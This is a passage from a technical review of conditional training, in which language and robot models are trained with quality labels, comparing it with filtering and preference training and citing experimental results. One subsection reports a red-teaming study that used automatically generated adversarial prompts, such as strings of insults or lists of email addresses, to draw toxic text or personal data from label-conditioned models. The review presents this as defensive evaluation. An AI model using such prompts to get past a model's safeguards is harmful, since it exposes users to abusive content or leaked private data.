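where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This has the form of Bayes' rule. The base distribution is the prior belief, the exponential of the reward acts as the evidence, and π* is the updated belief.

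*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves that π* maximizes the objective. Substituting the formula for π* turns the objective into β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*.

If the preference is all-or-nothing, such as never using a curse word, the target is the base distribution with the unacceptable texts removed and the rest scaled up. Conditioning on a perfect label gives this same distribution. The acceptable texts keep their relative probabilities, so the outputs remain varied.

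With a numerical reward, the penalty weight β determines how strongly the evidence counts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) compares a very weak penalty to treating the evidence as absolute truth, while a strong penalty makes the update modest. If the reward is 1 for an excellent document and 0 for any other, a β of about 0.11 makes half of the outputs in the worked example excellent, with a selection pressure of only 3.9 nats.

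Conditioning on the 0.018% label took 8.6 nats to reach the same result. Preference training with a perfect reward leaves the other half of the outputs as varied as ordinary documents. With the label, that half is drawn only from the one in 11,000 ordinary documents that the labeller accepted by mistake. Much of the 8.6 nats therefore comes from concentrating probability on the labeller's mistakes.

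Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derived the largest possible gain in average reward for a given KL divergence from the base model. If the base model's rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the limit is σ × √(2 × KL), so doubling the maximum gain requires four times the divergence. Conditioning on an exact top-1% label produces a divergence of 4.6 nats and raises the average reward by 2.7 standard deviations, compared with a limit of 3.0.

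The researchers also compared real training methods with this limit on safety and summarisation tasks. Best-of-n came close to it, but three common forms of preference training (PPO, GRPO and DPO) fell well short, so having the right target distribution in theory does not guarantee that training will reach it.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley describe two kinds of failure that both apply to labels. The target can be wrong because the reward or label does not capture what people want, or the model can fail to match a good target. People's preferences are also noisy. In two preference-training projects the paper cites, pairs of annotators agreed on only 68% and 72% of comparisons.

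Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), presents conditional pretraining as another way to condition a model on human preferences, starting at the beginning of training. In preference training, developers can select more strongly by lowering β, which raises the probability of the highest-reward texts until the model produces almost nothing else. But a label can raise a text's probability by a factor of at most 1/q, so a larger gain requires a rarer label or more than one.

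### Labels on every sentence

Using many labels seems to avoid the shortage of examples. Suppose each document has twenty sentences, and half of all sentences are labeled "good". If the labels are independent, only about one document in a million (2^20) has the label on all twenty sentences. Asking for "good" on every sentence therefore selects for about the top millionth of documents, a pressure of 13.9 nats, even though half of the training sentences have the label.

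In real documents, the labels are far from independent, because careful writers tend to write many good sentences in a row. If each good sentence has a 90% chance of being followed by another, about one document in 15 has twenty good labels, so the selection is only 15-fold. In the worked example, one document in 10,000 is excellent. If every sentence in those documents is good, at least one document in 10,000 has all good labels, so the selection cannot exceed 10,000-fold.

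A document can also have good labels throughout without being excellent. Twenty clear and accurate sentences can form an essay that repeats itself or never makes its point. The precision of the combined labels is the share of documents with all good labels that are excellent as a whole, and sentence-level scores don't measure this. Taylor's bound also loosens with each label, and in the independent case it allows the expected cost to rise a million-fold. This fits MIRI's warning that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

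Choosing a good sentence at each step also gives a different distribution from conditioning on the whole document. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) illustrates this with strings of three binary digits. All eight strings are equally likely, and the target is a string with exactly one 1. Exact conditioning gives 001, 010 and 100 a probability of one third each.

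A procedure could choose the digits from left to right, excluding only those that would make success impossible. The first digit is then 0 or 1 with equal probability, since both can still lead to a valid string. After a 1, only 100 is possible, so that string comes up half the time, and the other two come up a quarter of the time each. This happens because the procedure gives both first digits the same probability, even though 0 leaves two ways to succeed and 1 leaves only one.

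To condition exactly, the model has to take later success into account at every step, as *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) notes:

p(next word | text so far, success) ∝ p(next word | text so far) × P(success | text so far and next word)

The second factor can matter a great deal in an essay. Suppose half of all essays open with a modest claim and half with a bold one, and both openings are equally well written. Nine in ten of the modest essays are good, compared with one in ten of the bold ones. A model that chooses sentence by sentence opens with the bold claim half the time, while a model conditioned on the whole essay being good does so 10% of the time.

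*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (2023) describes this as giving more weight to early words that make later success easier. Without that weighting, the model may get stuck with an opening that has few good continuations. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) warns that step-by-step constraints can lead to improbable text from which it is difficult or impossible to recover.

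If a model has learned a whole-document label well, conditioning on it accounts for where each opening is likely to lead, because the model produces openings in the same proportions as the labelled documents. Sentence labels don't account for how the rest of the document will turn out, and how strongly they select also depends on how developers use them during sampling. Korbak and colleagues allowed repeated "good" tokens only in the code task. In the other two tasks, the model received one such token, at the start.

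Developers could correct for the missing foresight with sequential Monte Carlo, which keeps several drafts at once, drops the unpromising ones and copies the others. If a model has learned to predict its own labels, developers can weight each draft by the probability the model gives to "good" before the next line. They lose this information if they only block the "bad" token.

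## Evidence on avoiding bad text

In most experiments with quality labels, the goal was to stop models from writing bad text, such as insults or private data. Avoiding such text is easier to test than excellence, because a classifier or a short program can check thousands of samples.

### The founding experiment

Korbak and colleagues trained separate models for offensive text, personal data and Python style. Each had 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and was trained on 3.32 billion tokens.

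The researchers compared ordinary training with conditional training and four other ways of using the same scores. Filtering dropped the documents with the worst average scores and repeated the rest to keep the total number of tokens the same. Unlikelihood training lowered the probability of the words in badly scored sentences. Reward-weighted regression kept every sentence but gave well-scored ones more weight in the loss. Advantage-weighted regression based the weight on how far a sentence's score exceeded the score the model predicted.

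To test each model, the researchers drew 4,096 short samples and graded them with the same scorer that had labelled the training data. For offensive text, the scorer is a classifier that estimates the probability that a text is toxic. This probability averaged 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after conditional training, the lowest of any method. The average was still falling when training ended, so more data might have lowered it further.

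For personal data, the grade is the number of names, email addresses and similar items per character. Conditional training reached 0.0013, or about one item in every 770 characters. But the "good" sentences in the training data contained no detected items, so a model that followed the label perfectly would have scored about zero. Part of the gap may arise because the samples had a label only at the start.

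In the Python task, only filtering led to fewer style violations than conditional training. Filtering was the best or second-best method at avoiding bad text in all three tasks, but it reduced general ability more. In the personal data and Python tasks, it moved the models' predictions further from a much larger model's predictions than any other method did.

Conditional training had little effect on performance on language tasks. The researchers fine-tuned each model for GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The model trained to avoid offensive text scored 71.4 and the one trained to avoid personal data scored 72.5, compared with 72.1 for the ordinary models. Conditional training reduced the variety of words in the samples, but not severely.

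The same scorer labelled the training text and graded the outputs, so these results show how well the models did by that scorer's measure, including any mistakes it makes.

### Adding labels late

Korbak and colleagues also tested introducing labels later, training models without them on the first half or nine-tenths of the data and with them on the rest. In the personal-data task, the score was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels on the second half, and 0.0023 with labels on only the last tenth.

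They conclude that learning good behaviour from the start is better than learning bad behaviour and then unlearning it. But the models that received labels late also received fewer of them, so the experiment does not separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount. Adding new tokens also set the late runs back temporarily, and this setback took up almost a third of the shorter run.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) varied when models got comments on their training documents, but not how many. Instead of labels, they inserted short first-person comments into about a tenth of the documents. Half of these documents, by number of tokens, were harmful. Another language model wrote the comments, following a list of principles. One model with 3 billion parameters got the comments throughout its 500 billion tokens of training, and another got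 the same comments only at the end.

Early comments did more to make the model follow the principles and choose well in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. Late comments worked at least as well against jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model break its rules. Timing therefore seems to matter only for some behaviours. The same may not be true of "good" or "bad" tokens, which carry far less information than a written comment.

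### Prompts that work against the label

Korbak and colleagues also searched for prompts that would draw out bad text despite the label. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, wrote the prompts, and the researchers scored each by the average grade of 512 responses. They then showed InstructGPT four prompts, chosen to favour the successful ones, and had it write 20 more.

After ten rounds of attack, the conditionally trained models were still up to ten times better than the ordinary ones at avoiding offensive text and personal data. But their responses kept getting worse without clearly levelling off, so a more persistent attacker would probably have got further. Unlikelihood training produced the most robust model on offensive text but the least robust on personal data.

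Some prompts drew worse responses than the averages suggest. The worst prompt listed for the ordinary model, a string of insults, drew responses with an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the worst prompt listed for the conditionally trained model. But in the tests for personal data, a list of email addresses drew 0.058 items per character from the conditionally trained model, presumably because it continued the list, while the worst prompt listed for the ordinary model drew only 0.036.

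Castillo and colleagues tried to make labels harder to override. They gave the labels a separate channel, and they spliced training passages together so that the model would rely less on the preceding text. Their 3-billion-parameter model withstood adversarial prompts that defeated other steering methods on comparable models. A 400-million-parameter version was also more robust than an ordinary design of the same size trained with the same recipe.

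### How much text needs a label

Google added toxicity tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data for PaLM 2, its 2023 large language model. Korbak and colleagues report that this gave good results but give no figures, so it is hard to tell from PaLM 2 how many labels are enough.

*Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues, 2023) tested this directly. The researchers cut their training data into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each sample's toxicity from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, a widely used classifier. They then added an opening such as "This is a non-toxic post" to some of the samples that scored below 0.1, and a matching "toxic" opening to 90% of those that scored 0.5 or above.

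The researchers tested the models on about 100,000 unfinished sentences. They put the non-toxic opening in front of each sentence and generated 25 short continuations. The *toxicity probability* is the chance that at least one of the 25 is toxic.

For a model with 357 million parameters, this probability was 0.35 after ordinary training. It fell to 0.25 when 3.8% of the training samples had the non-toxic label, to 0.18 when 17% did and to 0.14 when 31% did. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, it fell from 0.37 to 0.18, 0.15 and 0.14 at the same percentages, so labeling 3.8% of the samples produced most of the reduction.

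A rare quality would probably be harder to learn from so few labels. The researchers chose the labelled samples at random from the 35% of the collection that scored below 0.1, so the unlabelled text contained many more samples of the same kind.

Exact scores worked much worse than coarse ones in this study. A toxicity score written to two decimal places reduced the toxicity probability by only 7%, compared with 36% for a label with two values. Fan and colleagues had found the opposite for educational quality, but they measured test scores without a label rather than control over the output.

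### Labels against filters

Prabhumoye and colleagues also compared labels with filtering, in models of up to 8.3 billion parameters. Their filter replaced the 4.14% of samples that scored 0.5 or more for toxicity with less toxic ones, so all the models trained on the same amount of text. The results for the largest models were as follows:

| Method | Toxicity probability | Language tests | Recognising offensive posts |
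|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.35 | 64.9 | 54.7 |
| Filtering | 0.28 | 64.8 | 61.0 |
| Labels in training, none at sampling | 0.30 | 65.3 | 61.7 |
| Labels in training, non-toxic label at sampling | 0.11 | not tested | not tested |

Without a label at sampling, the labelled model did almost as well as the filtered one, probably because most toxic samples carried the toxic label and only about 0.6% of the unlabelled text was toxic.

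Using a label to request non-toxic text worked far better than filtering, but the two methods applied different standards. The filter removed text that scored 0.5 or more, while the label denoted text that scored below 0.1. In the smallest models, lowering the filter's threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 and then 0.35 reduced the toxicity probability from 0.29 to 0.25 and then 0.23, compared with 0.15 for the label. The researchers did not try a filter at 0.1, which would have left them with about a third of their samples and too little clean text to replace the rest.

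Stricter filters discard much more data. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), filtering a large web collection at toxicity thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of its documents.

In these results, losing data matters more than losing toxic examples. The filtered 8.3-billion-parameter model got better at recognising offensive posts, although Prabhumoye and colleagues had expected filtering to make models worse at this. In a separate test with a small model, they removed toxic documents without replacing them, and this ability fell by 8%. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found that models that were large enough and trained for long enough predicted text better with an unfiltered collection than with any filtered version. Those filters targeted low-quality text rather than harmful text.

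Later studies have tested whether models comply with harmful requests. *Safety Pretraining* describes 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on text in which a warning tag takes up 5% of the positions in harmful passages. During sampling, a search procedure keeps several candidate continuations and, at each step, discards the half most likely to produce the tag next.

The researchers added their changes to the training data one at a time. They then trained each model as a chat assistant and fine-tuned it on harmless mathematics problems, which tends to weaken safety training. Finally, they measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

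| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All the web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus harmful text rewritten with context | 33.6% |
| As above, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| As above, plus lessons on ethics | 20.0% |
| As above, plus warning tags and the search procedure | about 8% |

The drop from 20% to 8% combines the effects of the tags and the search in a model that already had the rewritten text, refusals and lessons, so it does not show what tags would do alone. When the researchers added tags only after pretraining, about 30% of the requests succeeded. But that model had ordinary pretraining, so it seems to have lacked the other additions as well as the early tags.

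Training only on the safest text made the model less safe than training on everything. The researchers' explanation is that a model that never sees unsafe text cannot learn how to respond to it. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in models of the same size trained on 600 billion tokens.

Under ordinary sampling, their model trained only on safe text was the least safe before fine-tuning. It also answered 6.0% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for the model trained with the tags and rewritten text from the start. With the search procedure, introducing the tags and rewritten text early also produced the safest models, both before and after fine-tuning. The models trained only on safe text lacked the rewritten text and refusals as well as the tags, so this is not a direct comparison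 of tagging with filtering either.

Minder and colleagues also trained a model on filtered data, leaving out the harmful documents that made up 5.5% of the training tokens. All the models trained with comments resisted jailbreaks better than the filtered one. However, the comments added 2.7 billion tokens written by a capable language model. The result supports teaching a model how to judge harmful text, but it doesn't show whether a simple tag would have been enough. Prabhumoye and colleagues' models still provide the cleanest comparison of filtering and tagging, despite the different thresholds.

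Filtering can also prevent a model from learning something at all. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text as a test case. They estimate that their largest models needed 7,000 times as much compute to reach a given level of medical ability with filtering as without. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) applied filtering to 6.9-billion-parameter models, aiming to build safeguards that people cannot easily undo in openly released models.

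A model trained with labels also learns the bad text, and a user can get that text by prompting with the toxic label. Developers still filter out this kind of material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal data before pretraining.

### How strongly the labels selected

Removing bad text takes much less selection than reaching excellent text, as in the earlier example of a collection in which 1% of documents are offensive. In the toxicity task of Korbak and colleagues, the average toxicity score fell 13-fold. If the score is read as the probability that an output is offensive, the chance of an inoffensive output rose only from 98.6% to 99.9%.

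Prabhumoye and colleagues' non-toxic label represents text like the cleanest 35% of the collection. By the 1/q limit, conditioning on this label can make excellent passages at most 2.9 times as likely.

The toxicity label in the founding experiment was much stricter. The researchers used a cautious threshold, labelling only about the safest 5% of sentences "good", so conditioning on that label could make such sentences up to 20 times more common. But the classifier judged only offensiveness, and most of the sentences labelled "bad" were probably harmless. The sentences labelled "good" were the ones that looked least offensive, and they were not necessarily well written.

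The results also don't show whether the model learned to write like that top 5%. A sentence needed a toxicity score of 0.00056 or less to count as "good", while the model's samples averaged 0.0011, about twice that. A few offensive samples among thousands of very safe ones could produce that average, but so could typical samples that fell just outside the top 5%.

The Python task came closest to testing skill. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems with automatic tests, conditional training did worse than ordinary training when the model was asked for tidy lines. Filtering and the two weighted methods matched or beat conditional training. Only filtering caught up with ordinary training, and it did so when the models had 100 attempts at each problem.

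## Evidence on producing more skilled work

To test whether conditioning improves skill, researchers need labels that track skill more closely than the checks for tidy code that Korbak and colleagues used. The most extensive attempt with language models is Cui and colleagues' Introspective Training, which uses grades and critiques from a language-model judge.

### Grades from a language-model judge

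Cui and colleagues first trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 106 billion tokens of web pages, questions and answers, mathematics and code. They labelled only two sources, one of mathematics and one of code, which supplied about 22% of the training tokens. For comparison, they trained another model on the same mix without labels.

The labelled model averaged 48.7 over eight tests, compared with 43.1 for the ordinary model. The largest gains were in mathematics. Scores rose from 35.8 to 50.2 on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and from 42.2 to 53.9 on MATH, which contains harder competition problems. HumanEval scores rose from 32.8 to 37.7, and scores on MBPP, which contains short Python tasks, rose from 50.2 to 58.4. Scores on multiple-choice tests changed less, and the score on one set of science questions fell by two points.

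The researchers then ran the comparison on a model that had already trained on 95 billion tokens. Ordinary training on the mix brought its average to 46.8, training with labels to 53.1, and training with critiques to 55.7. With no label at test time, the labelled model also scored 46.8, so its gain over ordinary training again depended on having the label at test time.

The score on the two programming tests is the average success rate over 20 attempts at each problem. The label raised this rate on HumanEval from 37% to 51%, so a typical attempt became more likely to work. But Cui and colleagues did not report how many problems each model solved at least once in many attempts, so these results cannot show whether the label let a model solve problems it could not have solved otherwise.

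GSM8K has a large influence on the averages. When the researchers labelled every document in the mix instead of only the two mathematics and code sources, the average was 53.2, but GSM8K alone rose from 29.7 to 68.5. They suspect this happened because the mix contains GSM8K's own training problems. The average of the other seven tests is 49.3 with ordinary training, 51.1 with labels on everything, and 54.7 with labels on the mathematics and code only. Labelling ordinary web pages seems to have weakened the effect, perhaps because the judge's grades are less reliable for them.

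### Which label to ask for

The "high" label was often not the best choice, although it is the one a user would naturally ask for. The table shows the scores for each label after continued training on the general mix, mathematics alone or code alone.

| Label in the prompt | Eight-test average (general mix) | MATH (mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | MBPP (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 46.8 | 38.9 | 35.6 | 49.6 |
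| None | 46.8 | 35.2 | 37.5 | 40.1 |
| Low | 46.6 | 34.4 | 38.5 | 58.5 |
| Medium-low | 50.4 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 60.6 |
| Medium | 52.2 | 45.1 | 42.0 | 59.6 |
| Medium-high | 53.1 | 49.0 | 43.2 | 56.6 |
| High | 51.7 | 48.5 | 36.0 | 50.3 |

The reported average of 53.1 comes from using the "medium-high" label. Using "high" would have given 51.7, still 4.9 points above ordinary training. For the models trained only on mathematics or code, the reported gains of 8 to 11 points are based on the label that scored best on each test.

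Cui and colleagues chose these labels by their scores on the tests, not on a separate set of problems. This tends to inflate the reported scores, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck. They also let the ordinary model use whichever of the same labels scored best, or no label, which makes the comparison fairer.

The search mattered more for critiques, because the researchers tried up to 50 of them. The best critique raised the ordinary model's average from 46.8 to 49.6, although that model had never trained on critiques. Its MATH score rose from 39.6 to 48.7, higher than the critique-trained model's 46.5. The fair comparison is therefore between the critique-trained model's average of 55.7 and the ordinary model's 49.6. Much of that difference comes from GSM8K, and on the other seven tests the averages are 55.2 and 52.4.

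In the code runs, asking for "high" barely beat ordinary training, and asking for "low" did better than asking for "high" on both tests. Only about 3.5% of the code documents had the top grade, so by the 1/q limit the label could have made excellent code up to 29 times as common. But the judge graded code by the same criteria as prose, such as writing style and educational value, rather than by whether the code ran. Cui and colleagues suspect that the judge favoured conventional, template-like code.

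The failures fit this explanation. On MBPP, the code model wrote programs averaging 1,474 characters when asked for "high", compared with 915 for "medium-low". When asked for "high", it also tried more often to load libraries that the test environment lacked, which caused 11.7% of attempts to fail, compared with 4.1% for "medium-low".

Some of the benefit came from having a label at all. Only the mathematics and code documents in the general mix had labels, so even "low" marked a text as mathematics or code. After training on this mix, the model scored 61.5 on MBPP with "low", 59.4 with "high" and 52.1 with no label. Selection for quality cannot explain these scores, but the pattern could arise if the labels worked partly by marking a text's source.

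The researchers also had to change MBPP before the label helped. The standard version calls each function by a fixed name, such as *find_Volume*. With the "high" label, the model tended to use more descriptive names, such as *calculate_triangular_prism_volume*, and 58% of its attempts used the wrong name, compared with 4% without a label. It scored 21.8 with the label and 49.6 without. Putting the function's first line in the prompt corrected the names and produced the scores of 59.4 and 52.1 reported above.

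Of the attempts at the standard version that used the right name, 53.9% passed with the label and 50.3% without it. The label clearly changed the style of the code, but it seems to have had less effect on whether the code worked.

### Labels late in training

Cui and colleagues also tested a stronger model, with 12 billion parameters. They took versions already trained on 12 trillion and 18 trillion tokens and trained them further on up to 34 billion tokens of mathematics or code.

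| Model | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 12 trillion tokens | 82.9 | 56.7 | 43.8 | 49.1 |
| Then ordinary training | 77.9 | 60.0 | 55.2 | 62.0 |
| Then training with labels | 84.2 | 66.9 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| After 18 trillion tokens | 92.1 | 77.6 | 59.0 | 59.6 |
| Then ordinary training | 78.3 | 66.1 | 59.7 | 60.0 |
| Then training with labels | 87.5 | 69.6 | 70.0 | 55.3 |

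At 12 trillion tokens, training with labels beat both the starting model and ordinary training on all four tests. At 18 trillion, both kinds of further training made the model worse at mathematics, though the decline was smaller with labels. The labelled model's clearest gain was on HumanEval, where it rose 11 points above its starting score, but it fell 4 points on MBPP.

The researchers also fine-tuned the 7.5-billion-parameter models on three collections of worked answers, keeping the labels for the one trained with them. The labelled model's overall average was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than the ordinary model's. This lead was much smaller than after pretraining, though the tests were different. Replacing the separate grades with comparisons between documents added another 0.7 points in the one collection where they tried it. Cui and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the careful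 selection of these collections, which left fewer differences for the labels to mark.

The models rarely solved some of the problems in these tests. After fine-tuning on the most general collection, the ordinary model solved 4.7% of the problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, and 5.1% of those from 2025. The labelled model solved 4.0% and 6.4%. Averaged over all three collections and both years, the ordinary model solved 20.6% and the labelled model 21.0%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of difficult programming problems, the ordinary model averaged 15.2% and the labelled model 14.9%.

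So the labels improved typical attempts at moderately hard problems but made almost no difference on the hardest ones. This is weak evidence against a larger effect, because the fine-tuning data contained little poor work. But it is the closest Introspective Training comes to testing the labels' effect on rare successes, and excellent work did not become noticeably more common.

### Knowledge tests and filtering

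The gains on mathematics and code also help explain why asking for the top quality score gained Fan and colleagues' model only 0.4 points. Nearly all of that gain came from one set of common-sense questions, where the score rose from 41.0 to 44.3, still below the ordinary model's 45.1. Such tests mostly measure which of several given answers is most probable under the model. A label can help more when the model has to write out a solution. In Cui and colleagues' general mix, the "medium-high" label raised the score on MATH by 12 points but the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, by only 2.

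Training with richer descriptions of each document may improve a model's scores on knowledge tests. *KoCo* (2026) continued the training of Gao and colleagues' 1.6-billion-parameter model on 8 billion tokens of web text. Ordinary training lowered the average over ten tests from 52.4 to 51.6, and training only on the half of the documents that a classifier rated highest kept it at about the starting level. Labelling the documents with "knowledge coordinates" gave the highest average. The starting model had already trained with web addresses as labels, so this gain was in addition to any from those labels.

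Cui and colleagues tested whether they could drop the poorly graded mathematics documents. They trained models on the top grade alone, the top two grades or the top three, keeping the labels each time. Including the lower grades helped, and the advantage grew with more training. The model trained only on the top grade eventually got worse, probably because it was trained repeatedly on too small a collection. Weaker documents can therefore be useful alongside labels, but the experiment did not include a filtered collection without labels.

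### Faster programs

The quality of programs can be measured more exactly, because a computer can check their answers and time them. In *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits*, Shypula, Madaan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models to make programs faster, using speed as the label. In one of their examples, a slow program adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop, and a fast one computes N(N + 1)/2.

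The training data contained about 78,000 pairs of slower and faster programs that people had written for 1,474 competition problems. Each faster program got a tag from 1 to 10 for how its speed ranked among solutions to the same problem, with "10/10" for the fastest tenth. At test time, the researchers gave the model a slow program and asked for a "10/10" version.

When Shypula and colleagues timed 500 pairs of identical programs on real hardware, one copy appeared on average 1.12 times as fast as the other. In the most misleading 5% of pairs, it appeared 1.91 times as fast. Tags based on such timings would have given top grades to some programs that only appeared fast by chance. The researchers avoided this by running every program on a simulated processor that gives the same time on every run.

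A tagged model with 13 billion parameters made the test programs 5.65 times as fast on average, compared with 3.66 times for the human edits. The model had eight attempts at each program, and the researchers kept the fastest one that passed every test. Only 71% of the programs had a correct version among the eight, and the researchers counted the rest as unchanged. The 5.65-fold figure therefore combines the effects of fine-tuning, the tag and choosing the best of eight attempts, so it does not measure the speedup from a typical attempt.

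The best results came from a different method, fine-tuning GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on the fastest human edits and on machine-written examples at least five times as fast as the originals. With eight attempts per program, the model reached a 6.86-fold speedup. With 40 attempts, it reached 9.64-fold, slightly more than the 9.56-fold speedup from taking the fastest human solution to each problem. This is an excellent result, but it took many attempts and an exact way to choose the best one.

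Later projects have pursued speed without testing speed tags. *PerfCoder* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write out a strategy for speeding up a program. The model achieved a 1.94-fold speedup in a single step, compared with 1.73-fold for a similar model trained only on the best of Shypula and colleagues' pairs, without speed tags. *RLPF* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward a 32-billion-parameter model for the measured speed of its own code, instead of labelling existing programs. About 85% of the model's correct programs then ran faster than the baseline ones, so this result concerns typical programs.

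### Folding laundry with good and bad examples

Robot models learn from recordings much as language models learn from text. A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction and predicts the movements that a human operator or an earlier model made in that situation. Developers usually train such models on careful demonstrations, because a model trained on clumsy ones will move clumsily.

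Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a 5-billion-parameter robot model that trains on clumsy recordings as well. The prompt for each recording includes three quality labels:

- **Speed** is the length of the recording in time steps, rounded to the nearest 500. At the 50 steps a second that most of the robots use, "2000" means about 40 seconds.
- **Quality** is a score from 1 to 5 that a person assigns to the whole recording.
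- **Mistake** says whether the robot made an error in the current segment, such as failing to grasp an object.

To get good work, the researchers asked for quality 5, no mistake, and a speed that only 15% of the training recordings for the task exceeded. They left all three labels out of 15% of training examples to make guidance possible, and they used guidance on some difficult tasks.

According to Physical Intelligence's announcement of its model *π0.7* (2026), the labels let the model learn from recordings of earlier models at work without treating them all as examples to follow. These recordings are plentiful but vary in quality, so training on them would ordinarily risk teaching poor movements.

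Ai and colleagues tested this idea on folding T-shirts and shorts. They ranked the human operators' recordings by speed and folding quality, and made four training sets: the top 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings, and all of them. They trained two models from scratch on each set, one with labels and one without.

The model kept improving as the training set grew and the average recording got worse, provided the recordings were labelled; without labels, adding the weaker recordings could make the model worse. This result is the closest parallel in robotics to the comparison of labelling and filtering in language models, and it supports keeping weak examples and labelling them. But it covers only one task, with one model for each combination of data and labels.

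The researchers ran two further comparisons on laundry, espresso making and box building. In one, they removed the labels but kept the data. In the other, they kept the labels but removed all recordings of earlier models. Both changes made the robot worse on every task, with the greatest difference in throughput (successes per hour), which depends on speed as well as reliability.

The typical run therefore improved, and much of the improvement was in speed. The full model also matched specialist models tuned for single tasks with reinforcement learning, and it had higher throughput than they did in laundry folding and box building. That is strong performance for a general model, though its training data included recordings of those specialists performing tasks.

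### Three robot models compared

Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*. They trained three robot models on 5,000 demonstrations (about 35 hours) that volunteers and other contributors had recorded in a simulator. They then fine-tuned each model on 354 demonstrations of 24 new tasks and tested it 1,200 times.

A program graded the demonstrations using positions recorded by the simulator. It divided each task into approaching the object and moving it, and calculated the share of moments at which the next ten frames brought progress. The researchers split these scores into five equal groups and added labels such as "Quality: 5" to the instructions. On 50 demonstrations that people also judged, the program's scores correlated only moderately with the human ones (0.53).

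The researchers gave every demonstration the top label during fine-tuning and asked for the same label in the tests. The table compares the success rates with those of plain imitation. The last column gives the average and standard deviation over three training runs.

| Robot model | Plain imitation | With labels | Relative gain | Relative gain over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 57.4% | 58.0% | 1.0% | 3.9% ± 5.8 |
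| SmolVLA | 5.1% | 8.8% | 73.8% | 23.4% ± 45.4 |
| X-VLA | 25.8% | 27.8% | 8.1% | 5.6% ± 5.4 |

SmolVLA's gain was as high as 73.8% because its baseline was so low. With labels, it succeeded in 106 trials instead of 61, and still failed more than 90% of the time. Over three runs, the average gain was less than a third as large and varied widely between runs. Across all nine pairs of runs, the labelled model did better in six, worse in two and equally well in one.

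Other uses of the same grades sometimes worked better than conditioning. For X-VLA, training only on the better half of the data (filtering) beat conditioning under both scoring rules, whether they graded whole demonstrations or short stretches. For SmolVLA, conditioning was the best method. For π0.5, conditioning did about as well as giving good examples more weight, and both did better than filtering.

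Conditioning usually worked better when each label covered a whole robot demonstration rather than a short stretch of one. Korbak and colleagues found the opposite for text, where labels on single sentences or lines worked best. One possible reason is that a fixed label describes the style of the whole demonstration, while a label that changes from moment to moment mostly reflects which part of the task the robot has reached.

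It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the grades. The researchers took models pretrained without labels and fine-tuned them with the top label on every demonstration, so the label carried no information about quality. Adding the label this way raised X-VLA's success rate by 1.75 percentage points, compared with 2.08 for the full method. It raised SmolVLA's by 0.83 points, compared with 3.75 for the full method, and slightly lowered π0.5's.

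Asking for the top label did not always help either. After pretraining and fine-tuning with labels, X-VLA did better in all three runs when the test prompt left the label out. Any benefit it got from quality labels must therefore have come from learning rather than sampling, whereas Cui and colleagues found the reverse in language models.

These weaker results are compatible with those for π0.7. Yan and colleagues counted successes but did not measure successes per hour, the measure on which the labels helped π0.7 most. Their data set was also far smaller, and a second round of training on new tasks may have weakened what the models had learned about quality.

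The researchers also tested the method on a real robot arm, with 24 trials of each of ten tasks. The π0.5 model succeeded in 9.6% of trials without training on the simulated demonstrations, in 31.7% after training to imitate 19,250 of them without quality labels, and in 32.5% with the labels. The demonstrations added 53 successes in 240 trials, and the labels added two more.

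## Asking for better than the training examples

In the experiments so far, users asked for labels that the model had seen in training. A user who wants better work might instead ask for a higher score or a faster time than any training example achieved.

Suppose a robot model trains on 10,000 recordings of shirt folding, each labelled with its length. About 1,500 recordings last 40 seconds, three last 25 seconds, and none is shorter. Asking for 40 seconds is a *common request*, and the model has many examples of it. Asking for 25 seconds is a *rare request*, which the model may have learned poorly. Asking for 15 seconds is an *unseen request*.

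The training loss does not determine how the model responds to a request it has never seen. The loss adds up the model's errors on the training examples, so it contains 1,500 terms for 40-second folding and none for 15-second folding. Two models could respond differently to "15 seconds" and still have the same loss. A model will produce something, because it uses the same parameters for every label. It may continue the trend from slower to faster recordings and succeed, or it may move so fast that it drops the shirt.

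A combination of labels can be missing from the training data even when each label is common. For example, a language model may have trained on many top-graded documents and many documents about plumbing, but no top-graded documents about plumbing.

Ai and colleagues keep their requests within the data, asking π0.7 for the 15th percentile of recording length instead of the record time.

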